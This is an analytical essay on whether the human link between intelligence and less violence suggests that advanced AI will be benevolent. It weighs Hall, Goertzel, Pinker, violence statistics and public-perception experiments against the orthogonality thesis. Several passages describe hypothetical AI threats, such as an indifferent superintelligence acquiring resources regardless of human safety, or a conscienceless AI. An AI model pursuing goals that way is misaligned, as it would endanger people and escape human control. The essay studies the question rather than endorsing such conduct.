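# Does the human link between intelligence and declining violence suggest that advanced AI will be benevolent?

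## The argument that smarter machines will be kinder because smarter humans are

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect machines far more intelligent than people to treat people well. They point out that more intelligent people commit fewer crimes on average, and that human societies seem to have grown less violent as they became more educated and knowledgeable. If intelligence has this effect on people, they argue, much greater intelligence should have a larger effect. Their view conflicts with a common worry in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. The worry is that a very capable machine may effectively pursue goals that have nothing to do with human welfare.

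### Hall's virtuous machines

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall gave the clearest statement of this argument before 2015, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, chapter 20 of his book *Beyond AI* (2007). Hall claims that criminality has a strong negative correlation with IQ, and that almost all career criminals are poor as well as less intelligent. He explains the correlation by arguing that lying, cheating and stealing benefit people only in the very short term, and that a smarter person is more likely to understand this and act on it.

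Hall cites World Bank figures from 2006 to show that honesty makes people better off. Total wealth per head was $439,063 in high-income countries and $7,532 in low-income ones. About 80 per cent of it was "intangible capital" in the rich countries, against 59 per cent in the poor ones. Roughly half of the rich countries' intangible capital was people's education and skills, and the rest was the value of their institutions. The figures are decent evidence that trustworthy institutions go with wealth, but weak evidence about intelligence, because they do not measure it and because a working court makes honesty the better policy for people of any intelligence.

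Hall's other claim is historical. He says that forty thousand years ago people lived in tribes of a few hundred and were more or less constantly at war, whereas now they live mostly at peace in societies that span continents. Because human genes have hardly changed since then, he suggests that our ideas have improved instead. He writes that "the reason we have gotten better is mostly because we have gotten smarter". By "smarter" he means here that we hold better ideas, the science and ethics that many generations have built up, rather than that we have better brains. In the claim about crime, though, it meant a high individual IQ. A population can acquire better ideas without anyone's IQ changing, and a person with a very high IQ can hold terrible ideas, so the two claims support each other less than they seem to.

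Hall expects an AI to consist entirely of human ideas, with no animal heritage underneath. If ideas made us better, he argues, an AI could take the best of them and go further. It could read all of moral philosophy, game theory, history and economics and understand them better than we do. Hall also lists advantages that don't depend on human ideas. A machine need not have sexual jealousy or an instinct that lets authority override conscience, and it would not expect to die before facing the consequences of its misdeeds. He thinks AIs have a very good chance of becoming better moral creatures than humans.

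He also hedged this heavily. Hall called an AI without a conscience a "superhuman psychopath" and thought it almost certain that someone would build one, probably within two decades. He expected corporate AIs to start out self-interested, aggressive, opportunistic and selfish, and military ones to have different but equally disturbing motives. He pointed out that any goal brings some self-interest, because two agents that want the same resource for different ends will each prefer to hold it, even if both are trying to serve humanity. Human morality also evolved among rough equals, and if one AI pulls far ahead, the evolutionary pressure toward reciprocal altruism (helping those who will help you back) may vanish. His remedy was to start with traits that a self-improving machine would have no reason to discard, such as knowledge of game theory and an ability to give guarantees that others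 can trust. Hall wanted builders to put a conscience in at the start because he did not think intelligence alone was enough, though he expected intelligence to keep and refine that conscience.

In *Beyond AI*, a review of Hall's 2007 book of the same name, the blogger Peter (2007) criticized two weak points. He thought Hall had noticed the danger of unequal abilities and then dismissed it, and he asked whether the Neanderthals would have fared any better had they learned to trade with humans. He did not find the answer obvious, and Hall himself notes that our nearest relatives were exterminated as *Homo sapiens* spread. Peter also remarked that the low intelligence of career criminals is reassuring only if the number of criminals is all that matters. We learn little from the average criminal when one fairly smart wrongdoer can do enormous harm, as Peter thought Mao had. People who fear superintelligence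 are worried about one very capable agent doing great harm, so a correlation across millions of people, most of whom could never do much damage, gives little reassurance.

### The argument step by step

Hall did not set his reasoning out as a list, and different writers skip different parts of it. Spelled out, the argument needs something like this:

1. Among individual people, higher intelligence goes with less crime and violence and more cooperation.
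2. Intelligence causes at least part of that difference.
3. Societies have also become less violent as their members became more intelligent or better educated, and for the same reason. (Here the argument passes from individuals to societies.)
4. So in human beings, greater intelligence leads to better treatment of others.
5. It would do the same in any mind, whatever that mind's origin, drives and upbringing. (Here the argument passes from humans to machines.)
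6. Advanced AI will be far more intelligent than any human.
7. Therefore advanced AI will probably be benevolent.

Step 3 moves from individuals to societies, but an effect that holds between individuals can vanish when everyone changes by the same amount. Suppose clever people stay out of prison mainly because they get better jobs than their neighbours. Raising everyone's intelligence equally would then not change who gets the better jobs, and might not change the crime rate either. The claim about historical change therefore needs its own evidence.

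Data about people cannot directly establish step 5, because every person in the data has a human brain, had a human childhood and needs other humans. Step 5 could therefore be false even if the evidence for steps 1 to 3 were excellent.

An IQ is a test score on a scale where the average of a reference group is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. About two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, and a person at 130 scores higher than roughly 98 per cent of the group. People who do well on one mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as rotating shapes in the head. Psychologists infer from this a common factor that they call general intelligence, or *g*, which IQ tests measure imperfectly. Both IQ and *g* describe differences among people, so it is not clear what an IQ of 130 would mean for a machine that had already read every test.

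Writers on AI usually use "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Ben Goertzel, a long-time AI researcher, defines it as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of advanced AI, prefers "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning skill at steering the world toward a chosen result in many different fields. Neither definition limits what the goals are. The word "intelligent" therefore changes meaning between step 1, where it refers to a score on a human test, and step 6, where it refers to the ability to achieve goals.

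A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two quantities move together across a group. IQ and crime are negatively correlated, which means that where one is higher, the other tends to be lower. Some or all of this correlation may exist because a third factor affects both, which is called confounding. Poverty is one candidate, based on Hall's own remark about career criminals. If poverty lowers test scores and also pushes people toward theft, some correlation would remain even if intelligence had no effect on honesty. Step 2 depends on how much of the correlation is left after researchers account for such factors.

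Benevolence means caring about the welfare of others for its own sake, but much of Hall's optimism concerns behaving well out of self-interest. In one of his examples, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys in an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you trade him twelve widgets for the eight doohickeys. You end up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you half an hour longer to make alone, and Joe has twelve widgets, which would have taken him four hours longer. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Hall concludes from it that far more productive AIs would still gain by trading with us. That may be true, but the trade works even if you don't care about Joe, and he is safe only as long as the half-hour you save is worth more to you than whatever you could get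 by taking over his workshop.

The last term is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom (in 2012) and Stuart Armstrong (in 2013) put forward. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Because the thesis is only about what is possible, it is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and moral behaviour in practice, as Myers and Everett point out in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026). Facts about humans therefore cannot refute it, and someone can accept it and still say that intelligent machines will *probably* be kind. But it does mean that step 5 needs a supporting reason to think the minds we build will resemble us in this respect.

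### Who else has argued this way

In the 2012 dialogue, Goertzel came close to this argument but did not make it. He imagined a superintelligence bent on reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, a goal he called stupid. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standard of somebody else's goals, and that a machine could pursue it very intelligently under either man's definition of intelligence. Goertzel then predicted that a highly intelligent system that interacts freely with the world, and can revise its top-level goals in light of experience, would be very unlikely to end up with that goal. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this, but said Muehlhauser's side had none for the opposite view. He did not appeal to IQ, crime or the history of violence in that exchange.

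By 2025, Goertzel was basing his argument on living creatures. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligence will kill everyone, he grants that an arbitrarily intelligent mind could in theory have arbitrarily stupid values. But he argues that in practice certain kinds of mind develop certain kinds of values. Mammals, he says, are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to have more compassion and warmth. Humans are more intelligent still, which lets them empathise with creatures less like themselves, so their compassion tends to reach further.

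This version compares species, so statistics on crime don't bear on it. It also has a confounding problem, because mammals differ from reptiles in many ways besides intelligence, and an animal that nurses its young benefits from emotional warmth however intelligent it is. Goertzel adds that training can shape the behaviour of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This suggests that builders can give a machine good values, which is, if anything, evidence against the idea that those values arrive with intelligence. Most of Goertzel's hope rests on the design the builders choose, who owns the system, and the uses that shape its early learning. He says explicitly that none of this guarantees a good outcome.

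The economist Scott Sumner went further in a 2025 appearance on *Doom Debates*, a podcast about AI risk. He follows the philosopher Richard Rorty, for whom moral claims can be true only in a sense that depends on a society and its history, so his argument does not rely on moral facts that any clever being would discover. He thinks our own culture probably still makes moral mistakes, which a wiser AI could correct. An unaligned AI, meaning one that does not share its makers' values, might then turn out more ethical than an aligned one. For example, he says an AI built by Nazis would feel more for Jews if it failed to absorb its makers' values. This shows that departing from terrible values can be an improvement, but leaves open what happens when the makers meant well. Sumner's main target, however, is the prediction that catastrophe is nearly certain, and to counter that he needs only a serious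 possibility of a better outcome.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made a related argument about education and enlightenment, but the boldest version is about gifted children. In *Solace*, Alan Thompson (2025), who used to advise the families of child prodigies, describes intelligence and goodness as inseparable. He begins with Lewis Terman's study of more than 1,500 bright Californian children, which started in the 1920s. The average nine-year-old in the study scored like a fourteen-year-old on tests of "trustworthiness" and "moral stability". Thompson then turns to the Defining Issues Test, which presents moral dilemmas and gives higher scores to people who rate general principles as important. The education researcher Miraca Gross had given the test to exceptionally gifted children, and Microsoft researchers gave it to language models in 2023. Two of the children Gross tested,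 with IQs of 170 and 163, scored 50 and 48. The average was 44.1 for university students and 28.7 for high-school students. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, scored 29.84, and its successor GPT-4 scored 55.68. Thompson concludes that ethical sophistication grows with intelligence "in silicon as in carbon".

The comparison rests on two children and three models, and the models' IQ figures are Thompson's own estimates. The main problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the test measures what someone considers relevant to a dilemma rather than what they do when honesty would put them at a disadvantage. Thompson defines benevolence as a steady tendency toward fairness and kindness, which a moral reasoning score does not measure.

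Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with mail bombs, had an IQ of 167, which makes him an awkward case for Thompson's argument. Thompson blames a week that Kaczynski spent isolated in hospital at nine months old, and infers that language models are safe from such damage because they do not suffer as humans do. But if he is right about the cause, the link between intelligence and kindness depends on something that an ordinary infancy supplies and one bad week can destroy, and a language model has no infancy. Thompson also takes comfort in the lack of a precedent for an amoral superintelligence, but this is not evidence of safety, because no superintelligence of any kind has existed.

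### Pinker keeps intelligence and motive apart

Much of the historical evidence in this debate comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who holds that violence has declined over the long run, partly because people reason better. He does not extend this trend to machines. In contributions to the website Edge in 2014 and 2015, and again in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he treats intelligence as the ability to find new means to an end, and the end itself as a separate matter. He uses this distinction to argue against people who fear AI. The urge to dominate, he argues, evolved in a competitive primate through natural selection, and a machine designed by engineers need not have it.

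Hall had already rejected this line of thought in 2007. He names Pinker among several commentators who had suggested that AIs would lack our baser instincts and so would need no moral restraints, and he replies that somebody could program such instincts in.

Pinker's distinction also weakens the optimistic argument. If a brilliant machine need not want power, it need not want our welfare either, which leaves step 5 unsupported. The machine may still lack malice, but *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, explains why many researchers think that is not enough. A sufficiently powerful AI could threaten humanity merely by being indifferent to whether humans survive, because extra resources help with nearly any goal and an indifferent machine would acquire them without regard for anyone's safety. The argument therefore has to show that smarter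 machines would care about people. Statistics on crime and war mostly record how seldom people attack each other, which falls well short of showing that they care about each other.

### How readily people draw the inference

Many members of the public seem to share Hall's and Thompson's expectation. Myers, at Warwick Business School, and Everett, at the University of Kent, ran nine experiments to find out whether people infer morality from intelligence in machines. They preregistered all nine, filing their plans before collecting the data. They report a total of 3,895 participants, although the nine samples they list add up to 3,913. They recruited people in the UK for the five main studies through Prolific, an online platform.

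In one study by Myers and Everett, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. They were asked to assume that experts had correctly judged Tom or OmegaAI to be extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality, and then rated the other qualities on a seven-point scale. People rated the highly intelligent agent as more moral, whether it was Tom or OmegaAI. In a second study, 739 people read about a sudden breakthrough that raised Tom or OmegaAI from very low to superhuman intelligence. Morality ratings rose for both, but by 0.89 of a point more for OmegaAI.

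These readers may have meant only that a smarter system would know more about moral rules, which is a reasonable thing to expect. To test this, participants in the next two studies were told to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they might be. They rated moral competence (knowing the norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, explaining a judgement) separately from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). Participants expected both to rise, competence more than motivation. In the version with a breakthrough, which had 362 participants, perceived motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for the human. So people expected a machine that had only become better at achieving its goals to care more about others as well. In a final study, 365 people rated directly how much the boost in intelligence would change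 each trait. They again predicted more moral motivation, but by about the same amount for the AI and the human.

These are judgements about imaginary agents in short written descriptions, made by a mainly British sample, so they are evidence of what people believe, not of whether the belief is true. It is also unclear why participants made the link. They may have applied their beliefs about humans to machines, but Myers and Everett doubt that this is the full explanation because the link was sometimes stronger for the machine. They also consider whether participants assumed that well-meaning developers would make the machine ethical. Earlier work by Koverola and colleagues (2022) found nearly the opposite for people. Readers associated superhuman cognitive ability gained through neurotechnology with immorality.

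In all five main studies, people trusted the AI more when it was more intelligent, but they did not reliably fear it less. In some of the nine experiments they thought the smarter AI was more dangerous, in others they thought it was less dangerous, and in others there was no difference. In the final study, they expected the same increase in intelligence to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

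## The long decline of violence and what explains it

The historical step of the argument from human evidence rests mostly on Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Pinker compiles statistics, some going back thousands of years, on murder, war, torture, slavery and other kinds of violence, and concludes that nearly every kind has declined.

Pinker defines violence as physical force intended to injure, whether an individual or a government uses it. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he explains that he leaves out economic inequality and verbal aggression because a book about every bad thing would not be coherent. He usually counts deaths as a share of the population alive at the time. He claims that violence has fallen, but not that it cannot rise again. Better reasoning is one of several causes he proposes, but not his main explanation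 for the best-documented decline, that of murder in Europe.

### Homicide in Europe

The criminologist Manuel Eisner published the standard long series on murder in 2003. For the Middle Ages and the early modern period, he collected several hundred local estimates that historians had made from coroners' rolls and from court and town records. Each estimate divides the number of recorded killings by the probable population of the place. For recent times he used national statistics. In Pinker's summary of the series, Western European homicide fell from about 40 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century to 1.3 at the end of the twentieth, a thirtyfold drop. Eisner's averages by century, in killings per 100,000 people a year, are roughly these:

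| Period | England | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 23 | 32 |
| 15th century | no estimate | 41 |
| 16th century | 7 | 19 |
| 17th century | 5 | 11 |
| 18th century | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 20th century | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Different regions have surviving records for different centuries, so the apparent rise between the first two rows may mean little.

Homicide is the easiest crime to track over a long period because, as Pinker remarks, a dead body is hard to explain away. The population estimates needed to calculate a rate are less reliable. Two killings a year in a town of 5,000 is a rate of 40 per 100,000, but if the town really had 8,000 people, the rate was 25. Sara Butler, a historian of medieval English law, is among those who criticize such figures in *The Darker Angels of Our Nature* (2021), a volume of replies to Pinker edited by Philip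 Dwyer and Mark Micale. Medieval population totals are largely guesswork, and an accusation in a court roll does not prove that a murder took place. Such errors could easily double or halve a medieval rate, but they are unlikely to have produced a thirtyfold fall that appears, at different dates, in England, the Low Countries, Scandinavia, Germany and Italy.

Better medicine can't explain most of the fall in the murder rate, because most of it had happened by the late nineteenth century, and doctors could do little for a stab wound before then. Medicine could have lowered the rate since then without making anyone less violent, because some people now survive wounds that would once have killed them.

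### Five forces, and when they could have acted

Pinker proposes five historical forces behind the various declines:

- **The state**, which he calls Leviathan after Thomas Hobbes. A government that punishes violence makes attacking others less profitable, and people who can go to court have less need of revenge.
- **Commerce**. Trade makes other people worth more alive than dead.
- **Feminization**. Societies that give women more power and respect tend to glorify fighting less.
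- **Cosmopolitanism**. Reading, travel and mass media help people to see the world as strangers see it, and to sympathize with them.
- **The escalator of reason**. People increasingly apply knowledge and logic to human affairs, and come to see violence as a problem to solve rather than a contest to win.

The escalator of reason is the only one of Pinker's explanations in which better thinking directly makes people less violent. He has called reason perhaps the most important psychological contributor to the long decline, and he links it to rising IQ scores through what he calls the moral Flynn effect. But the state and commerce can reduce violence even if everyone's intelligence and desires stay the same.

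Eisner's figures allow a rough test, because mass schooling came late. Prussia ordered children to attend school in 1763, but England and France made attendance compulsory only in the 1880s. The average homicide rate in Western Europe fell from 41 to 3.2 between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, and then to 1.4, so 95 per cent of the drop came in the early period. That percentage exaggerates the early decline, because a rate of 3 cannot fall by another 30. In proportional terms, the rate fell about thirteenfold before 1800 and a little more than twofold afterwards, which still puts about three quarters of the decline before 1800. England's rate rose slightly, from 1.5 to 1.7, in the century when its government built a national school system.

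A defender of the escalator can reply that people learned to read long before governments ran schools, but much of the fall in English homicide came earlier still. The rate had already dropped from 23 to about 7 by the middle of the sixteenth century, when perhaps one in five Englishmen could sign their names. More than half could by the middle of the eighteenth. Pinker himself attributes the fall in European homicide mainly to the growth of royal justice and trade. Here he follows the sociologist Norbert Elias, who thought that life under a central authority had taught Europeans to control their impulses.

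Eisner also found that killing declined most among the upper classes. Medieval noblemen had better access to tutors and books than their tenants, yet they fought and killed freely. If the best-educated people in a society once had no particular aversion to violence, then institutions partly explain the present link between education and peaceful behaviour.

The 1960s are also hard to explain by rising education. Pinker acknowledges that crime rose in Western countries in that decade and fell in the 1990s, and that robbery and rape rose and fell along with homicide. School and university enrolment grew throughout. Education may still have held violence down while crime was rising, but something else outweighed it.

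The escalator of reason better explains the humanitarian reforms of the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries, when European states gave up judicial torture, the burning of heretics and eventually slavery. Philosophers argued against these practices in detail, publishers spread their arguments, and legislators acted on them. Pinker points out that Christians had tolerated slavery for more than 1,500 years before Enlightenment writers attacked it, although Quakers and other Christians then did much of the campaigning. Arguments seem to have mattered here, but the change was in the ideas available to people, as Hall said of moral progress in general, and no one has shown that abolitionists had higher IQs than slaveholders. Pinker also says that reason reduces violence only if reasoners value their own well-being and live among others who can affect it.

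### Societies without a state

The contrast between people with and without governments is Pinker's main evidence for the first of his forces. He relies on archaeologists, who count skeletons with embedded arrowheads, fractured skulls and other signs of violent death, and on anthropologists, who reconstruct causes of death among recent hunter-gatherers and tribal farmers. By his figures, about 15 per cent of people in non-state societies died violently, five times the proportion who died in the wars, genocides and man-made famines of the twentieth century.

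These numbers are much less reliable than Eisner's. The share of violent deaths at the archaeological sites ranges from zero to 60 per cent, so the average depends heavily on which sites are included. Archaeologists are also likely to notice and publish a massacre. In *The Darker Angels*, the bioarchaeologist Linda Fibiger objects to treating a small, very mixed set of burials as a measure of prehistoric life. In the anthropological cases, many of the groups had already lost land to outsiders or acquired new weapons by the time anyone studied them.

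Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt raised a different objection in 2017. They compared war deaths in chimpanzee communities, small-scale human societies and the countries that fought in the world wars, and found that the share of a population that dies in war shrinks as the population grows. A band of 100 people that loses two men in a raid loses 2 per cent of its members. A country of 100 million would have to lose two million people to match that. Rahul Oka and colleagues, also in 2017, traced part of the pattern to the size of fighting forces, which grow more slowly than the populations behind them. After adjusting for scale, they found no significant difference between small societies and modern states at war in the share of the population that fought or in how deadly the fighting was.

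The lower risk is still real for someone who lives in a large country, but risk can fall without anyone becoming kinder or wiser. Falk and Hildebolt concluded that people in small societies are neither more nor less violent than citizens of states. A later cross-cultural study found the result given in its title, *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*. It also cites one earlier comparison in which state societies committed more atrocities, possibly because many of the recorded states were despotic.

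### War and the problem of heavy tails

Pinker says that the second half of the twentieth century was unusually peaceful because the great powers did not fight each other directly. Historians call this the Long Peace. He also argues that the first half was less exceptional than it looks, because at least nine earlier atrocities may have killed a larger share of the world's population than the Second World War did.

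That ranking rests on poor data. Pinker's list puts the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China first, with 36 million dead. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, give a range from 8 million to 36 million, and note that the high figures came from a drop in the tax census, which may only mean that fewer officials were left to count people. The list also compares a six-year war with a slave trade that lasted more than a thousand years. Pinker defends this by saying that the number of deaths matters, not how quickly they happened. That standard is reasonable for comparing the total harm of two events, but it does not show which century was more dangerous to live in. He concedes in the book, in a passage quoted in *Organized violence as a never-ending story*, that "we will never really know which was the worst century".

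Even with perfect data, war deaths would be hard to interpret because they have a heavy tail, meaning that a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. Suppose that out of every hundred wars, 90 kill 1,000 people each, nine kill 100,000 each and one kills 10 million. The average war then kills about 110,000 people, but without the largest the average is 10,000. Somebody who lives through 30 wars has a 74 per cent chance of never seeing the largest kind, and so will probably think war is about a tenth as deadly as it is. At the historical rate of roughly one new interstate war every two years, those 30 wars would take nearly sixty years, so even a quiet period that long can be luck.

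Real wars follow a smoother version of this pattern. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). The sizes of wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths fit a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in size makes a war rarer by the same factor, which he estimates at about 3.4. Of the 51 wars above that threshold, you would expect about 15 to have at least 70,000 battle deaths, four or five to have at least 700,000, and one or two to have at least 7 million. The two world wars were the only ones that large.

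Cirillo and Taleb examined 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 deaths each, from AD 1 to 2015. They found a tail so heavy that, taken literally, the average size of a war would be infinite, so that the average of the recorded wars would never settle down however many wars you added. The true average must be finite because no war can kill more people than exist. To deal with this, they replaced each death toll *y* with

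*z* = *L* − *H* ln((*H* − *y*) / (*H* − *L*)),

where *L* is the smallest toll considered and *H* is the world's population. For ordinary wars *z* is almost the same as *y*, but it grows without limit as *y* approaches *H*. They could then fit a standard heavy-tailed curve to *z* and convert the result back into deaths. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people (scaled to today's population), the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths, but the average implied by the curve was 36.9 million. On their analysis, the wars that happen to have occurred make war look about half as deadly as it is.

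They also looked at the gaps between wars. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, with enormous variation. If such wars start at random at that rate, the chance of going at least sixty years without one is slightly better than even. They found no trend in how often large conflicts begin in the records since 1500. But they overstate this result when they write that humanity has been "as violent as usual". That is a much stronger claim than failing to detect a change, and they had earlier said the data are neither for nor against a change in violence.

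Clauset calculated that the post-war pattern of less frequent large wars would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, as a quarter of the wars did. A large war began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, and every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. He simulated many histories in which the risk of war never changed, keeping the real starting dates and drawing the size of each war at random from the real sizes. In 62 per cent of these histories, at least one stretch was as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. If the risk is constant, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years is 43 per cent.

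The same calculation shows how weak the test is. Large wars began about half as often after 1940 as before. If the risk had really halved for good, Clauset's method would need well over 150 years of data to confirm it. Clauset accepts that the risk may have changed, and argues only that the change cannot have been dramatic.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He separated how often states start conflicts from how deadly those conflicts become. States used force against each other more often, relative to their opportunities to fight, during the Cold War than in the nineteenth century, and the rate fell sharply after the Cold War ended. He then fitted one power law to the deadliness of wars up to 1945 and another to that of later wars, and found no statistically significant difference between their slopes. If the slope is unchanged,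 a small war is as likely as ever to grow into a catastrophic one.

People have mistaken a quiet period for progress before. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting research, quotes the historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in 1858, 56 years before the First World War, that war was plainly in steady decline. He added that his country had recently enjoyed nearly forty years of peace, which he considered unparalleled.

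Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to divide deaths by world population. Pinker says yes, because the question is how likely a person is to die violently, and because a larger population contains more potential murderers and despots. Clauset replies that this assumes doubling the population of Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Since world population has grown so much, dividing by it will nearly always make violence seem to decline. Pinker's measure is the right one for a potential victim's risk, but it is less useful for deciding whether people have become less willing to start wars, which the argument from human evidence depends on.

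### Evidence that something changed around 1950

Other statisticians have tried to find when the pattern shifted, rather than comparing one long period with another. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) used the same kind of data on 95 interstate wars and modelled all the death tolls instead of only the largest. It found that the most likely date for a change was 1950, with smaller wars afterwards. The date is uncertain, and an earlier calculation by Hjort had pointed to 1965.

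Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for more than one change. Their method divides the series wherever doing so improves the fit by more than a set penalty. They first checked on simulated heavy-tailed data that it detected real changes without producing many false ones. In the main dataset, which includes civil and colonial wars, they found one change just before the First World War and another just after the Second, along with signs of a change in the 1830s and more robust evidence of one in the 1990s. This supports the Long Peace, but it looks more like the end of an exceptionally violent period from about 1910 to 1950 than a steady improvement. Schooling and scientific knowledge increased throughout that period, so they cannot by themselves explain both its beginning and its end.

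The strongest case for a decline comes from better data. The Correlates of War project, whose list Clauset and Braumoeller used, counts a nineteenth-century war as interstate only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm* that the list therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, when Europeans were conquering both. They used a newer list, Project Mars, with 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and found that wars began much less often after 1950. The evidence for a decline remained strong when they considered only larger wars, and became stronger when they divided deaths by world population. Contributors to *The Darker Angels* accuse Pinker of neglecting colonial violence, but adding the missing colonial wars to the data strengthened his claim about war, because most of them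 took place in the nineteenth century.

Some researchers object that improved military medicine lowers battle deaths even when just as many soldiers are hit. Spagat and colleagues agree, but see this as part of the decline, since armies chose to spend money on saving lives. They add that battle-death counts leave out soldiers who died of disease, once the main killer in American wars, and that including them would make the fall steeper. A larger limitation is that the list covers only conventional wars and stops in 2011.

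This work makes it more likely than not, though far from certain, that major war really declined after 1950. Spagat and colleagues give a political explanation. In their account, the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 showed both sides that trying to overturn the other's position could end in disaster, and the United States and the Soviet Union then learned to compete within limits. Their leaders were reasoning about consequences, but to protect their own countries from destruction, which does not require caring about the other side. Pinker doubts that nuclear weapons kept the peace, because countries without them also stopped fighting each other, and Canada and Spain never went to war over their fishing dispute.

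### Violence in the 2020s

Pinker wrote near the low point for war deaths. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, the most widely used source on current wars, counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946 (*UCDP*, 2026). Eight were between states, up from two in 2023 and also a record. Thirteen were wars, meaning they caused at least 1,000 battle-related deaths that year. Sollenberg and Öberg (2025) reported 61 conflicts and 11 wars for 2024.

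Uppsala University counted about 244,600 deaths from organized violence in 2025, the second-highest total for any year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 of them. Deliberate killings of civilians rose from 14,200 to 76,500, largely because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses data from the same Uppsala programme but gives a total of more than 255,000, which suggests how uncertain such figures are. Deaths from fighting between non-state armed groups fell to their lowest level since 2013.

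These deaths amount to about 3 per 100,000 people in the world. During the Second World War the figure was around 500 a year, based on an estimate of 73 million deaths that includes many Uppsala would not count. So the 2020s have not undone the long decline or settled the statistical dispute. The war in Ukraine is far above Clauset's threshold for a large war, but it appears to be the only interstate war from 2004 to 2025 to pass it, and one in 22 years is below the post-war average. The recent figures are harder to reconcile with the idea that knowledge and education push violence steadily down. Both kept increasing after 2011, while a few governments and militias made decisions that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

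Murder still kills more people than war in most years. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in its 2023 global study that there were 458,000 intentional homicides worldwide in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000 people. The rate was about 15 in the Americas and a little over 2 in Europe. Intelligence and education don't differ that much between the two regions, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as organized crime, firearms and the reach of the police.

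### Averages and extremes

In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier accepts Pinker's history but draws a gloomier conclusion. Pinker's trends describe the average person with average technology, but Schneier worries about the most extreme person with the most extreme technology, because technology steadily increases the damage that one attacker or a small group can do. He thinks Pinker's optimism is a bet that morality will keep improving faster than this destructive power grows.

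Suppose that one person in 100 million would destroy civilization if they could. In a world of eight billion, that is 80 people. If moral progress halves the proportion, the average person is slightly better, but 40 such people remain, and safety depends on whether any of them can get the means. Pinker suggests that, even with less powerful technology, three men (Hitler, Stalin and Mao) were responsible for most of the twentieth century's deaths from war and genocide. Peter's complaint that Hall's statistics on criminals left out the rare, capable wrongdoer therefore also applies to national averages.

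Schneier gives no measurements to support his claim that destructive power grows exponentially, and he says little about defences, which also improve. He admits that none of the disasters he describes has happened. Pinker similarly argues that 67 years without the use of nuclear weapons in war suggest that the risk is very small. But if the chance of a nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, 67 years would still pass without one about half the time.

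## Rising IQ scores and the claim of moral improvement

Pinker's escalator of reason depends on people having become better at reasoning. His main evidence is the rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century, called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, the philosopher who documented it in the 1980s. Pinker suggests that the skills behind the higher scores also made people less willing to hurt each other.

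### How Flynn found the gains

Every couple of decades, the publishers of IQ tests give them to a new reference group and reset the average score to 100, which hides any improvement. Flynn noticed that people who took both an old and a new version of a test nearly always scored higher on the old one, because the earlier reference group had performed worse. For example, the Wechsler test for children was published in 1949 and revised in 1974. At a gain of three points a decade, a child who scored 100 on the revised version would have scored about 107 on the original.

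Some armies have given young men the same test year after year, which provides another measure of the change. Dutch conscripts gained 21 IQ points on a test of abstract patterns between 1952 and 1982.

Both methods can mislead. A new version of a test may contain easier questions, and the mix of conscripts may change from year to year. In *To g or Not to g?*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) used both methods on the same 1,187 twin children from Louisville, Kentucky, tested between 1957 and 1999. Children born a decade later scored about three points higher on the same version of the test, and scores dropped by about 11 points in total over two revisions. Three points a decade is also the usual worldwide estimate for the twentieth century.

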